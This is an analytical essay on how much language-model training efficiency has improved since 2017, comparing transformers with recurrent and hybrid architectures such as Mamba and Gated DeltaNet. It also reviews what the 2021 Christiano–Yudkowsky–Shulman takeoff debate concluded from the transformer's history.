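### Ten times since 2018?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, tried to classify these gains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks the switch to the transformer made a huge difference and the Chinchilla correction was a later repair. By his estimate, everything else in the core learning method has probably added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, under 1.5 for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues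 tested, and 2 for those they left out, which multiply to at most 9.

To check this he used nanochat, a small open project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing. Karpathy puts the cost of GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000 (32 Google chips for 168 hours, at $8 an hour each), so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests one way to divide that up:

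| Source of the saving | Factor | Share, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 25% |
| Fitting the program to the chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| All together | 600 | 100% |

Only the hardware factor rests on a separate estimate, the 30% a year already mentioned. Byrnes picked the others to be plausible and to multiply to 600, so the check shows that his account can fit the facts, but other guesses might fit them too. The experiment published seven months later gives his account some support. Its recipes improved by 24% a year, close to the 26% a year implied by a factor of 5 over seven years.

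Commenters on Byrnes's post objected that he had relied on too short a list of innovations. One counted more than 40, against the six that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and named many from DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. This commenter said that Muon, a newer training method that can replace Adam, gave a factor of about 2 by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their study deliberately stopped in mid-2023 because it set out to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate for that period. Byrnes had first guessed a factor of 3 to 5, and he raised it to 10 after the comments.

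The same commenter offered an example of a large gain without distillation or synthetic data. Gopher, from 2021, matched the score of two open model families from 2023 on a test of common sense, using about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes thinks better data could explain this just as well, since Gopher's training text contained about 20 times as much material from books. Because the older model is the more efficient one, the example is better evidence of differences between laboratories than of progress over time. Whitfill's objection concerns this kind of difference.

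Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a very different total. Byrnes quotes him as guessing in 2025 that training efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Amodei describes frequent gains of about 1.2 times, occasional gains of about 2 times and, "every once in a while", gains of about 10 times. This is close to Hanson's 2008 description of many small insights and a few large ones. About 13 gains of 1.2 times multiply to one gain of 10 times, so whether small or large gains contribute more depends on how rare the large ones are, which Amodei did not say.

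Byrnes reads this as at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years and suspects that some of it is double-counted. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then works its way back to 60%. Its engineers have improved utilization by a factor of 1.5, but an outsider who multiplies this by the growth in chips counts the same gain twice. One reader objected that Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, which may have been much higher than in earlier years.

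### The NanoGPT speedrun

Claims about many small improvements are usually hard to check because companies keep their lists private. One public exception is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Contestants may change anything in the training recipe, and each new record builds on the previous one.

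METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the contest's 82 records from May 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, training time fell from about 45 minutes to under 2, a 33-fold speed-up. The first 18 records made training about 14 times faster, mostly by using or adapting techniques that other people had already published. From January 2025 onwards, the remaining 64 records cut the time by a further 57%. None of them cut it by more than 8%, and the average cut was about 1.3%.

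METR interviewed two prolific contributors and used an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record. In the later phase, each 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, and this hardly rose while the training time halved. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." An original change took about eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one. METR calls all these estimates highly uncertain, and the AI model's estimates matched the contributors' own only weakly.

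The contest is a very clear example of granular progress, but METR chose it partly because its progress was regular. METR mainly wanted to compare humans with AI systems, and an occasional breakthrough would have made that much harder. The rules also favour small steps. The target, the text and the hardware never change, so an idea that helps only at a thousand times the scale would not improve a contestant's result. A few ideas still proved useful outside the contest, including Muon, which contestants invented for the speedrun and large developers later adopted.

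The available estimates for refinements made after the transformer line up as follows:

| Estimate | Period | Gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, four refinements together | 2017 to 2023 | 1.33 | 0.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with mixture of experts and the Chinchilla correction | 2017 to 2023 | about 10 | 1.0 |
| The data experiment of 2026, recipes only | 2019 to 2025 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
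| Byrnes, without the Chinchilla correction | 2018 to 2026 | up to 10 | 1.0 |
| METR, the speedrun (training time) | 2024 to 2026 | 33 | 1.5 |

The speedrun has the highest figure because it started from a recipe that lacked already published techniques and because it counts every trick that suits one particular chip. But that figure is only about a third of the 4.2 orders of magnitude that compute grew on trend between 2017 and 2024. The rest of the list is about as large as the lower estimates of the transformer's gain and much smaller than the higher one.

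### What efficiency figures leave out

These figures measure how much compute a developer needs to reach a given score, so they leave out some of the most useful changes since 2017. Some of those changes allowed things that no amount of compute could have achieved before, and others are counted as growth in compute.

Some refinements help with long texts, a benefit that tests on short passages don't measure. Beyond a fairly short length, the keys and values a transformer stores take up so much memory that the chips sit mostly idle. In 2019 Shazeer proposed letting all heads share one set, which saved memory but made the model somewhat worse. Later versions shared them among small groups of heads, or stored them in compressed form, and recovered most of the loss. YaRN adapts a model trained on short passages to handle long ones. One of Byrnes's commenters cites an extension from 4,000 tokens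 to 128,000 in only 2,000 further training steps. Byrnes could not find a figure for the value of these refinements.

Large training runs also break in ways that small ones don't. The error signal can suddenly explode, memory can run out, and thousands of chips can spend their time waiting for one another. The experimenters who compared data with recipes think model research has mattered most in solving these problems, because it made larger amounts of compute usable, though it was worth little in their own small models. Published training runs achieved 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in 2022 to 2025, although the number of chips rose from one to tens of thousands. Keeping that percentage from falling took a great deal of engineering, all of which appears in the statistics as growth in compute. Compute's lead in the first table of this section therefore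 includes the effect of many small refinements.

The largest omission is post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, which includes learning from human ratings of answers and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Epoch AI's review lists estimated gains of 5 to 30 times for individual post-training techniques, and of roughly 10 times for early reasoning models on difficult science and mathematics questions. There is too little public data on the compute involved to work out a trend. Anson Ho notes that models improved during the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. One of Byrnes's readers doubts that anyone can separate data from method here, because collections of checkable problems were of little use for training until someone worked out how to learn from them.

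These gains also seem to depend on scale. Ho suspects that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. The factor of 10 for early reasoning models is close to his team's estimate for the transformer, but it comes from a few benchmarks where long reasoning helps, and the gain would hardly change a model's loss on ordinary text.

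## Could another architecture have done the same job?

Nearly all the models behind the gains since 2017 were transformers, so we can't tell from them what a different design would have done with the same money and data. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer known for his essays on scaling, argued about this with Paul Christiano in 2021, in the discussion after Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky.

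### The 2021 exchange

Christiano did not count the step from LSTMs to transformers as a dramatic innovation, because its measured effect was too small. But he said he would be surprised by an idea that made a method scale when it hadn't before. Branwen replied that the transformer was such an idea. Hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and he attributed this to the LSTM's scaling exponent. When he extrapolated Droppo and Elibol's speech results to the compute used for GPT-3, the transformer's advantage was only 6.4-fold. He considered this a minimum, because both designs were already close to the lowest possible loss on that task.

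Branwen then described a world without transformers, in which OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, seen little improvement, and gone back to small models. Google, Facebook and Chinese laboratories would not have built their large models. He compared the result to aerospace, where forecasters in the 1950s expected personal hypersonic craft that never came. In his view this required no guesswork, since "no magic RNNs dropped out of the sky" to keep the trend going.

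Christiano answered that the outcome depends on what other researchers would have tried and how well it would have worked, which nobody can learn "by simply looking". Attention was already popular in combination with LSTMs by 2017, so he asked what Branwen imagined happening differently. Attention might never have caught on, or everyone might have used it between two sequences without anyone thinking to use it within one. Christiano said he might agree with Branwen about what would have happened in some of these scenarios and still find them too implausible to be interesting.

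They also disagreed about the effect of a delay. Branwen thought that the longer researchers went without the transformer, the more unused compute it could have exploited when it arrived. Christiano thought recurrent networks stalled at about the scale researchers were then using, which left little unused compute for a new architecture to exploit. A hard takeoff would need something like methods that stall at 10²⁵ FLOP while researchers are already using 10³⁰.

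The MIT team's fitted lines give a rough estimate of how well Branwen's recurrent GPT-3 would have performed. The real GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. On those lines, an LSTM with that much compute would reach a loss of 2.96. A transformer would reach the same loss with only about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 15 times the compute of the big 2017 translation model. The LSTM would therefore be a very poor return on $10 million. But this extrapolates the lines even further than the 2023 estimate did, and the LSTM they were fitted to had no attention.

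### Recurrence that trains in parallel

Branwen's claim that no recurrent network came along to rival the transformer was fair in 2021. It is harder to defend now, because researchers have since built recurrent networks that avoid the LSTM's main handicap, the need to process words in order. These networks update their state linearly, like the ones that Martin and Cundy sped up in 2017:

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t

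Two steps of this kind merge into one:

h_2 = a_2(a_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1) h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)

Merging two neighbouring steps gives a result with the same form as a single step. A chip can therefore merge steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, covering about 1,000 tokens in ten rounds.

State-space models are a family of networks built on such linear updates. The early ones applied the same multipliers at every step, so they could not retain a name while ignoring the filler around it. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced a model without attention whose multipliers depend on the current token. With 3 billion parameters, it matched transformers twice its size, and on common-sense questions it averaged 4 points more than Pythia-3B, an open transformer of the same size. It also generated text five times as fast as similar transformers because it doesn't store keys and values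 for earlier tokens. In a separate comparison of models with up to 1 billion parameters, Mamba did better than transformers trained with a recipe based on Meta's Llama. Its inventors ran these tests themselves, and the models were small compared with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Mamba's history offers some support to each side. In the six and a half years between the transformer and Mamba, many researchers looked for a more efficient substitute for attention, and Gu and Dao judged that none of the variants had yet proved effective at scale across different kinds of data. A rival was hard to find even with a working transformer to copy from, which fits Branwen's view. But Gu and Dao also listed two recurrent designs from 2016 and 2017, QRNN and SRU, among the methods most closely related to theirs. The basic idea of a parallel recurrence that responds to its input was therefore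 in print before the transformer paper. The early version was not good enough by itself, since the recurrent network that Transformer-XL clearly beat on WikiText-103 was a QRNN.

Other researchers returned to the LSTM itself, and in 2024 a team that included its co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter introduced an updated version, xLSTM. The same year, Leo Feng and colleagues made the LSTM trainable in parallel by removing its gates' dependence on the previous state, though they tested this version only on small problems. For images, Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that convolutional networks matched vision transformers trained with similar compute. Convolution was the standard method for images long before 2017, so it would have been available without transformers. But it suits images because nearby pixels are strongly related, so the result is only weak evidence about long texts.

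### What a fixed memory loses

The strongest recent evidence concerns a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, or GDN. It descends from the fast-weight networks that Schmidhuber compares to transformers. Those networks store each value in a matrix W by adding v kᵀ, and values with overlapping keys get mixed up. GDN first erases part of what the matrix S already holds under the new key:

S_t = S_{t−1} α_t (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ, y_t = S_t q_t

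Here α_t controls how much the whole memory fades, and β_t controls how much the layer erases for a given key. When α_t = 1 and 2β_t = 1, the layer completely replaces the value the matrix returned for that key.

For "Rivers erode banks", the keys become (0, 1), (0.89, −0.45) and (1, 0), because GDN requires keys of length 1. The values stay (0, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Plain addition returns (1, 1.89) for the key of "banks", because it adds in part of the value of "erode". With erasing, the matrix returns exactly (1, 1). But the key of "rivers" now returns (0, 1.15) instead of (0, 2), because it overlaps with the key of "erode". Storing "erode" first erased part of the older value, which lowered its second number from 2 to 1.6, and then mixed in some of the new value, which lowered it by another 0.45. Storing "banks" changed nothing for "rivers", because their keys don't overlap. The matrix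 returns the latest value exactly, but an older value loses accuracy when a later key overlaps with its own.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, tested this weakness on short pieces of program code. In one task, the model looked up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. A network made only of GDN layers answered correctly 83% of the time for lists of 64 entries and 68% for lists of 128, where guessing would give 50%, while a transformer was nearly perfect. In another task, the program repeatedly swapped the values of five variables and the model gave the final value of one. The GDN network was nearly perfect on this task, but the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew. When a program combined the two tasks by swapping the positions to look up, only a network with both GDN and attention layers stayed reliable.

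The lookup task is artificial, but text often refers back to a name or phrase in an earlier passage. Merrill and colleagues cite work arguing that weak recall explains most of the gap in loss between linear recurrent networks and transformers. After 32,000 tokens, an attention layer in their setup stores 128 MiB of keys and values, even when groups of heads share them, while a GDN layer compresses the context into about 1 MiB.

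### Hybrids at full size

Mixing the two kinds of layer keeps some exact memory while using less computation than attention alone. Merrill's team, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, took Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three of every four attention layers with GDN. They trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, with nearly the same settings as the original. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training run used about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a little less than GPT-3's.

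The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. It reached the same score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 49% fewer, a gain of almost 2. At the end of the main training run, the hybrid was better at mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but worse at code (17.1 against 19.6). It did better on code only after a further stage of training.

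On a test of recall from long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the hybrid also used a newer way of handling positions in long texts, and with Olmo 3's method it scored 76.9. The layers that GDN replaced used a form of attention that saves compute by covering only the previous 4,096 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that GDN is better than full attention at recall from long texts.

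Merrill and colleagues also trained a transformer, a pure GDN network and a hybrid at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data. They fitted each family's loss with a formula that has separate exponents for parameters (α) and data (β). If a developer divides compute between the two as well as possible, the exponent for compute is αβ/(α + β):

| Design | α | β | Exponent for compute |
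|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
| Pure GDN | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 |

The pure GDN network's exponent is 88% of the transformer's, compared with 72% for the LSTM in the MIT experiment. Merrill's team found α and β statistically indistinguishable across the three designs, so the remaining gap may be noise. Each fit also has its own minimum loss, which affects the slope. Still, modern recurrence seems to have removed much of the scaling problem that Branwen described.

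The clearest result came from fixing both exponents at 0.22. The coefficient on the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. The hybrid's coefficient is only 12% lower, but loss falls so slowly with data that the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens, or (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), to match the hybrid on this term. The projections to larger sizes are much less certain. At 10²² FLOP the hybrid's expected loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

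Several companies have released hybrids. Dubach (2026), in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay that relies on other people's reports, describes the first three in this table:

| Model | Developer | Kind of recurrence | Share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba (2024) | AI21 | Mamba | 88% |
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | Alibaba | GDN | 75% |
| Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning (2025) | Microsoft | Mamba | 75% |
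| Olmo Hybrid (2026) | Allen Institute for AI | GDN | 75% |

Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's later Qwen 3.5 also use GDN. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which *HydraHead* (2026) cites, combines Mamba layers, attention and a mixture of experts. Speed is a large part of these models' appeal. Dubach reports that Jamba has three times the throughput of Mixtral, an open transformer.

Models without any attention are rarer. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) cites Falcon Mamba, whose developers called it the first competitive attention-free model with 7 billion parameters. Even xLSTM, the LSTM's successor, now has hybrid versions, and *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) applies distillation to them.

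None of this has displaced attention in the best models. According to Dubach, a survey in late 2025 found that the ten best models on every major benchmark were all transformers. The leading American companies keep their designs secret, so some of their models may be hybrids by now. According to Merrill and colleagues, the largest published hybrid has 9 billion active parameters, and the longest training run for a published hybrid used 36 trillion tokens. Training a model of that size on that many tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the compute that Ho and colleagues assumed for a leading model in 2024.

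### What the rivals owe to the transformer

Branwen raised an objection in 2021 that applies to most of this evidence. New networks without attention were already appearing, but he thought their designers had reached them by starting from a modern transformer and seeing how much of it they could remove, which they could not have done without the transformer.

Olmo Hybrid fits that description closely. A GDN head takes the same queries, keys and values as the attention head it replaces. Mamba is more independent, but its recurrent layer still absorbs the transformer's feed-forward network. However, layer normalisation, residual connections and Adam all predate the transformer, and RNMT+, a recurrent network from 2018, benefited from them. Researchers who had never seen a transformer would still have had most of the parts, but no finished example that worked at every size.

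The rivals also benefited from large, filtered collections of text and companies willing to pay for enormous training runs, both of which exist largely because spending on transformers paid off. A recurrent model trained in 2026 therefore performs much better than the same design could have in 2018.

Hardware and software, however, favor the transformer in this comparison. Dubach argues that the transformer won because it ran well in parallel on GPUs, and that any successor will have to do the same. In 2017 this was a real merit of the design, since the P100 chips that Vaswani and colleagues used had come out a year before their paper and weren't designed for transformers. Since then, engineers have spent years writing fast attention code and finding training settings that suit transformers, and a new design starts without that help. Gu and Dao had to write their own algorithm to keep Mamba's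 intermediate results from moving back and forth between slow and fast memory on the GPU. It ran up to three times as fast as earlier methods for models of its kind. With a simpler program, Mamba might have looked like a bad idea because it ran slowly, however well it learned.

Counting FLOP instead of hours removes the effect of fast code but not the effect of tuning. Merrill's team trained the hybrid with nearly the same settings as a transformer, and the hybrid still did better. So the bias toward transformers is not large enough to keep a team from finding a good alternative if it is willing to train one at full size. The bias could easily discourage a team that can afford only one attempt.

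### Three different histories without the transformer

Christiano's question about what Branwen was removing has at least three answers, and the later evidence bears on them unequally.

Branwen's prediction of a stall is most plausible in a history where attention never caught on. The MIT experiment compared a transformer with a plain LSTM, so the very large gains it found apply to this case. Mamba suggests that the stall would not have been permanent, since it has no attention and can compete with transformers at a few billion parameters. But this history is also the hardest to believe, because attention had already spread from translation to question answering and reading by 2016.

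In another scenario, researchers keep using attention but always alongside a recurrent or convolutional network, as ConvS2S did with convolution. Olmo Hybrid, a network of this kind, beat a similar transformer at 7 billion parameters, so a field that never dropped recurrence would not necessarily have stalled for lack of a good design. It would have needed recurrence that trains in parallel and attention within a single text, and both had been published by early 2017. The hybrids don't show how long researchers would have taken to combine the two. Even with the transformer to build on, the field did not produce the hybrid Jamba until 2024.

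In the last case, another group publishes the same design a year or two later. The rival work on removing recurrence in 2016 and 2017 makes such a short delay quite likely, while newer architectures provide no evidence either way. A later transformer would also have made a bigger jump. The trend in compute gives a 16-fold increase over two years, which on the MIT exponents would have increased the transformer's gain over an LSTM about threefold (16^0.39). This is a mild form of Branwen's point about unused compute. It assumes that companies would have kept buying chips at the same rate despite diminishing returns from recurrent networks. If they had bought fewer, the jump would have been smaller and the delay longer, because laboratories would have had to build up their computing power after the idea arrived.

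## What do the two sides of the takeoff debate conclude from the transformer?

Branwen and Christiano were arguing below the transcript of a much longer conversation. In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky spent ten days on a chat server trying to work out where their expectations about AI differed, and several other people joined in. The transformer first came up in passing, but by the last day Yudkowsky thought it offered one of the most promising ways to tell their views apart.

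### From AlphaGo to the transformer

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) began with Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, in which he argued that an incredibly intelligent AI will come after a slightly worse one that already transforms the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors but not that they would have nearly the same effect. He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI if one counts every part it borrowed, yet it broke the trend in Go. Yudkowsky also asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. By the same reasoning, the transformer's long list of borrowed parts does not show that its effect was small.

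A week later, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the difference between an innovation and an industry with Ajeya Cotra, who was forecasting AI progress at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Christiano thought that innovations start out small and bad, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, and that by the time they matter to the economy, many people are working on them and progress has become predictable. He thought large jumps happen mostly in areas where few people work.

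Go was his example of such a jump. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind rated its best program of 2017 about 3,200 points above the leading system of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate. That put the program 11 years ahead of the trend, which Christiano reduced to roughly ten after allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in playing Go well.

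Language modelling already looked like an industry to him. He estimated that an LSTM with continuing small fixes would lag behind a transformer by a factor of only about 3. He first put the improvement from the later steps to mixture of experts, and then to its simplified version, the Switch Transformer, at about the same size, but quickly corrected this to "somewhat smaller". Yudkowsky had not examined these claims in detail and was sceptical of them. The 2025 MIT experiment suggests that 3 was too low for large models, but the 2018 recurrent translation model shows that it was reasonable for small ones.

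They also tried to agree on what counts as a large change, and Yudkowsky offered to classify any idea Christiano named. He called layers that solve optimisation problems internally a large change. He said replacing attention with a lookup over a longer text would be a small change if the text became 3 times as long and a large one if it became 100 times as long. He considered Transformer-XL a large change with a small effect. He was tempted to call mixture of experts small, because he thought it did the same thing as the plain design in a different way. Christiano remarked that by these definitions large changes were arriving more than once a year, so counting them could not separate the two views. Yudkowsky answered that it is easy to find a big change to try but much harder to find one that works. Neither thought anyone could have predicted the transformer's importance before someone tried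 it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did expect different things from the next few models. Both thought that GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on and that later models would. Yudkowsky expected this to require a big architectural innovation, while Christiano thought that more layers, and perhaps a different training objective, would be enough. The public evidence since then fits Christiano better. Open models have changed surprisingly little in design, and reasoning models came from a new stage of training. But the leading laboratories keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't rule out a larger change.

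### Shulman's "additional miracle"

Carl Shulman, who researches the economics and risks of advanced AI, also argued the gradualist side. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he said that "huge kinks" in the loss curves for programming or university mathematics competitions would show that Yudkowsky was right, if a single discovery caused them instead of more compute. The discovery would need to have a much bigger impact than the transformer. Yudkowsky replied that sharp drops in loss didn't require a discovery much bigger than the transformer.

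Cotra explained that the gradualists set the bar so high because past trends in software already include steps like the transformer. Anyone who extends those trends already expects more such steps. Shulman made his own forecasts this way, citing OpenAI's finding that the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition halved every 16 months. Over two years, that is a factor of 2^(24/16), or about 2.8. If a company also spends ten times as much, the next model has about 28 times as much effective compute, which Yudkowsky rounded to 30. At the 16-month pace, a tenfold gain from one idea equals a little over four years of average software progress. Such a gain would stand out on a graph but could still be part of the trend.

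Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned what the history of bridge lengths and ship sizes had to do with whether there is a reachable algorithm that reasons at human level without enormous compute. Shulman replied that history is evidence about the space of ideas. With thousands or millions of people contributing, no single idea has dominated total progress, including in computer science. He already expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems improve their own hardware and software. An unprecedented algorithmic leap at the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle", so a forecast that includes both should be given a lower probability.

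The size of that penalty depends on whether the leap and the start of the acceleration are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that they are, and that a leap of this kind comes once in 50 years. The chance that it falls in the year when AI begins to accelerate its own development is then 2%. But if AI systems cannot take over AI research until someone finds a missing insight, finding it starts the acceleration, and the two must coincide. Yudkowsky expects something like this. Shulman's argument is therefore strong against someone who thinks existing methods would eventually let AI take over AI research, and much weaker against someone who thinks they will stall first.

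Shulman allowed that a milestone is disproportionately likely to fall during an unusually easy stretch of progress, such as when neural networks moved to GPUs around the time of AlexNet, but he thought most would still fall elsewhere. Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 was noticeable evidence for Christiano's view, because Christiano had predicted more narrowly that a scaled-up model would work so well. He warned that a theory gaining a little support each time a trend continues will lose more when the trend stops. Shulman was confident that the scaling laws would hold for another factor of 100 or so in compute, but not for another factor of 10 billion.

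### The fourfold bar

On 22 September, Yudkowsky said he expected trends within a single fixed technology to often break down, and trends that span several technologies to sometimes break upward "when new algorithms on the level of Transformers come out". Christiano said that the size of jump that would surprise him was shrinking, and that within a few years even a fourfold jump from one clever innovation would be very surprising.

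Two days later, Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have beaten that bar in its own year. Christiano first guessed that it probably would not have. After looking at the translation results, which he read as a gain of about 100 in German and 10 in French, he agreed that it would have. He said that such large gains were evidence against his view, though only one point among many, and that he did not expect others as big.

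The figures that persuaded Christiano were poor evidence for this concession, since a commenter who recalculated them got anything from no gain to more than 300-fold. The concession was still roughly right. The better estimates for 2017 put the gain between 3-fold and 9-fold, so the transformer only just passed the threshold when it appeared, though it probably passed it by far more at later levels of compute. A factor of 4 is also not very large next to the growth in budgets, because compute that doubles every six months grows by that much in a year.

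He expected smaller wins because of the size of the field. He counted something as an innovation only if the work behind it was small compared with all the work others had already put into the problem. A group that is large relative to all earlier efforts can make giant improvements, as he believed DeepMind had done with protein folding. A small group may get lucky or be much smarter, but this becomes less likely as more people join the field. AlexNet and the transformer were both big wins by small groups, though he thought the transformer's was much smaller. He guessed that the advantage anyone could gain this way was already below a factor of 10 in machine translation, which he admitted knowing little about, and would be below 2 for the tasks that transform the economy.

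Yudkowsky expected more advances as large as the transformer. He didn't think anyone would reach general AI by stacking more layers or accumulating shallow insights, and expected it to take "at least one more big one, maybe 2-4 big ones". He also thought the size of such advances was hard to measure early. An important idea may work only slightly better than existing methods when it is first demonstrated, and be 4 or 10 times as efficient a couple of years later because other people have added what it needed. He suspected that Christiano considered those additions the whole point.

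They then disagreed about the transformer's history. Christiano described it as taking the LSTM out of an LSTM with attention. Yudkowsky found it hard to say whether it was a big insight, but was sure that adding attention to LSTMs was not one. He thought the biggest insight in the field was how to train deep networks without their signals exploding or dying out. Christiano thought that this "really really seems like the accumulation of small insights", including attention and residual connections, which he considered the most important. Yudkowsky accepted that its history was complicated and that it did not strongly distinguish the two views. So the transformer was not his best example of a big insight, but he thought it might be the only one that gave its inventors a large jump immediately.

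### Do surprises shrink as a field grows?

Christiano's forecast is now five years old, and published results mostly support it. Three later advances each brought a smaller gain than the transformer. The Chinchilla correction of 2022 was worth a factor of 2 to 4 by most estimates, which puts it at the threshold. Muon gave about 2, by one commenter's account, and replacing most of a transformer's attention layers with a modern recurrence gave between 1.5 and 2.

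Mixture of experts and early reasoning models are two possible exceptions. Estimates of the gain from mixture of experts run from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20, and early reasoning models gave a gain of roughly a factor of 10 on difficult science and mathematics questions. One debater in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took the first of those models, o1, as a sign that large laboratories can still innovate when existing methods slow down. Both ideas seem to help much more at large scale than at small scale, which the argument from field size doesn't account for. Having many researchers makes it less likely that a good idea goes unnoticed, but a known idea can still become more valuable as compute grows.

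A shortage of big ideas is also hard to distinguish from a shortage of people looking for them. Yudkowsky was confident that many more ideas as important as the transformer remain to be found. He was much less confident that anyone pays researchers to search for them instead of doing work with predictable results. If many such ideas remain but few researchers are paid to look for them, a growing field could produce fewer large insights, and the record of the past five years would look much as it does now.

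Christiano did say what would count against him. If DeepMind beat Google's other AI group on translation with a tenth of the compute in the following year, that would be "a significant strike". If teams of 10 to 20 people were getting 100-fold speed-ups as transformative AI approached, the world would be very far from the one he described. Taken together, his conditions describe a fairly strict test:

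- The old and new systems should work on a task that many people have already tried hard to improve.
- The rival should be the best current system, because papers often claim a tenfold saving over the best system of two years earlier.
- The new system should match the old result with a tenth of the training compute. Getting a better result with more compute is easier to explain by spending.
- The work behind the new idea should be small compared with the field's total.

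Nobody has clearly met all of these since 2021. DeepSeek's R1 may have roughly matched o1 with a tenth of the compute, but that ratio is based on a guess, and DeepSeek was following OpenAI's idea. A reader of the discussion between Shulman and Yudkowsky proposed DeepL, a small competitor to Google in translation whose results the reader found noticeably better. Others could not find good evidence. The studies the reader checked disagreed about which service was better, and Google may not have been trying very hard. DeepL's compute was also unknown, so we can't calculate a ratio.

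Yudkowsky foresaw this difficulty, doubting that anyone would publish the necessary comparisons for expensive models. Christiano's fallback was to find roughly how much performance improves with a tenfold increase in size, then convert a new model's lead over its rivals into an equivalent increase in size. But companies now reveal little about the compute they use, so even this method relies on estimates.

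The record could count against Yudkowsky as well. He said that a few years of announcements in which companies spent 100 times as much and got much better results would be normal under Christiano's view. His own view allowed for that too, along with occasional brilliant new techniques in areas where people had already spent heavily. If general AI arrives through scaling and small refinements alone, he will have been wrong that insights were missing.

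### What later readers made of it

In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn compared the predictions from the original debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. 1a3orn thought the world looked much more like Hanson's view that progress comes from many small insights rather than a handful of big ones. The evidence included a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

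A reader objected that the key insight of the transformer was very simple, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in its compute and the engineering needed to use it. The first system to reach a new level often contains many hacks that later versions drop. The reader was willing to bet that within two or three years an extremely simple program would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency, with no more than two concrete insights separating it from GPT-3. Someone opened a prediction market on the claim. Nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2, gives the claim some support, but GPT-2 is a much easier target than GPT-4.

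1a3orn replied that the question was hard to answer because it contains several others. The improvements came from many people in different places and years, as Hanson expected. In 1a3orn's view, Yudkowsky looks better on whether AI in its final form will have an elegant design, and it is harder to judge whether researchers know at the time that they have found something important. The transformer fits all three remarks, because its parts came from many groups, its design is simple, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky believes anyone could have recognised its importance in advance.

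Counting small improvements also doesn't settle how accurate Hanson's predictions were. Another commenter pointed out that Hanson expected AI systems to make use of CYC, a large hand-built database of facts, well before they could make use of random human writing, but language models made use of the writing first. Hanson had also dismissed as "pure fantasy" reaching human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture". Models trained on raw text have come far enough to make that confidence look misplaced, and the transformer contributed more to this than any other architecture. However, one reader thought that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* interpreted some of Hanson's predictions in ways he would not have accepted.

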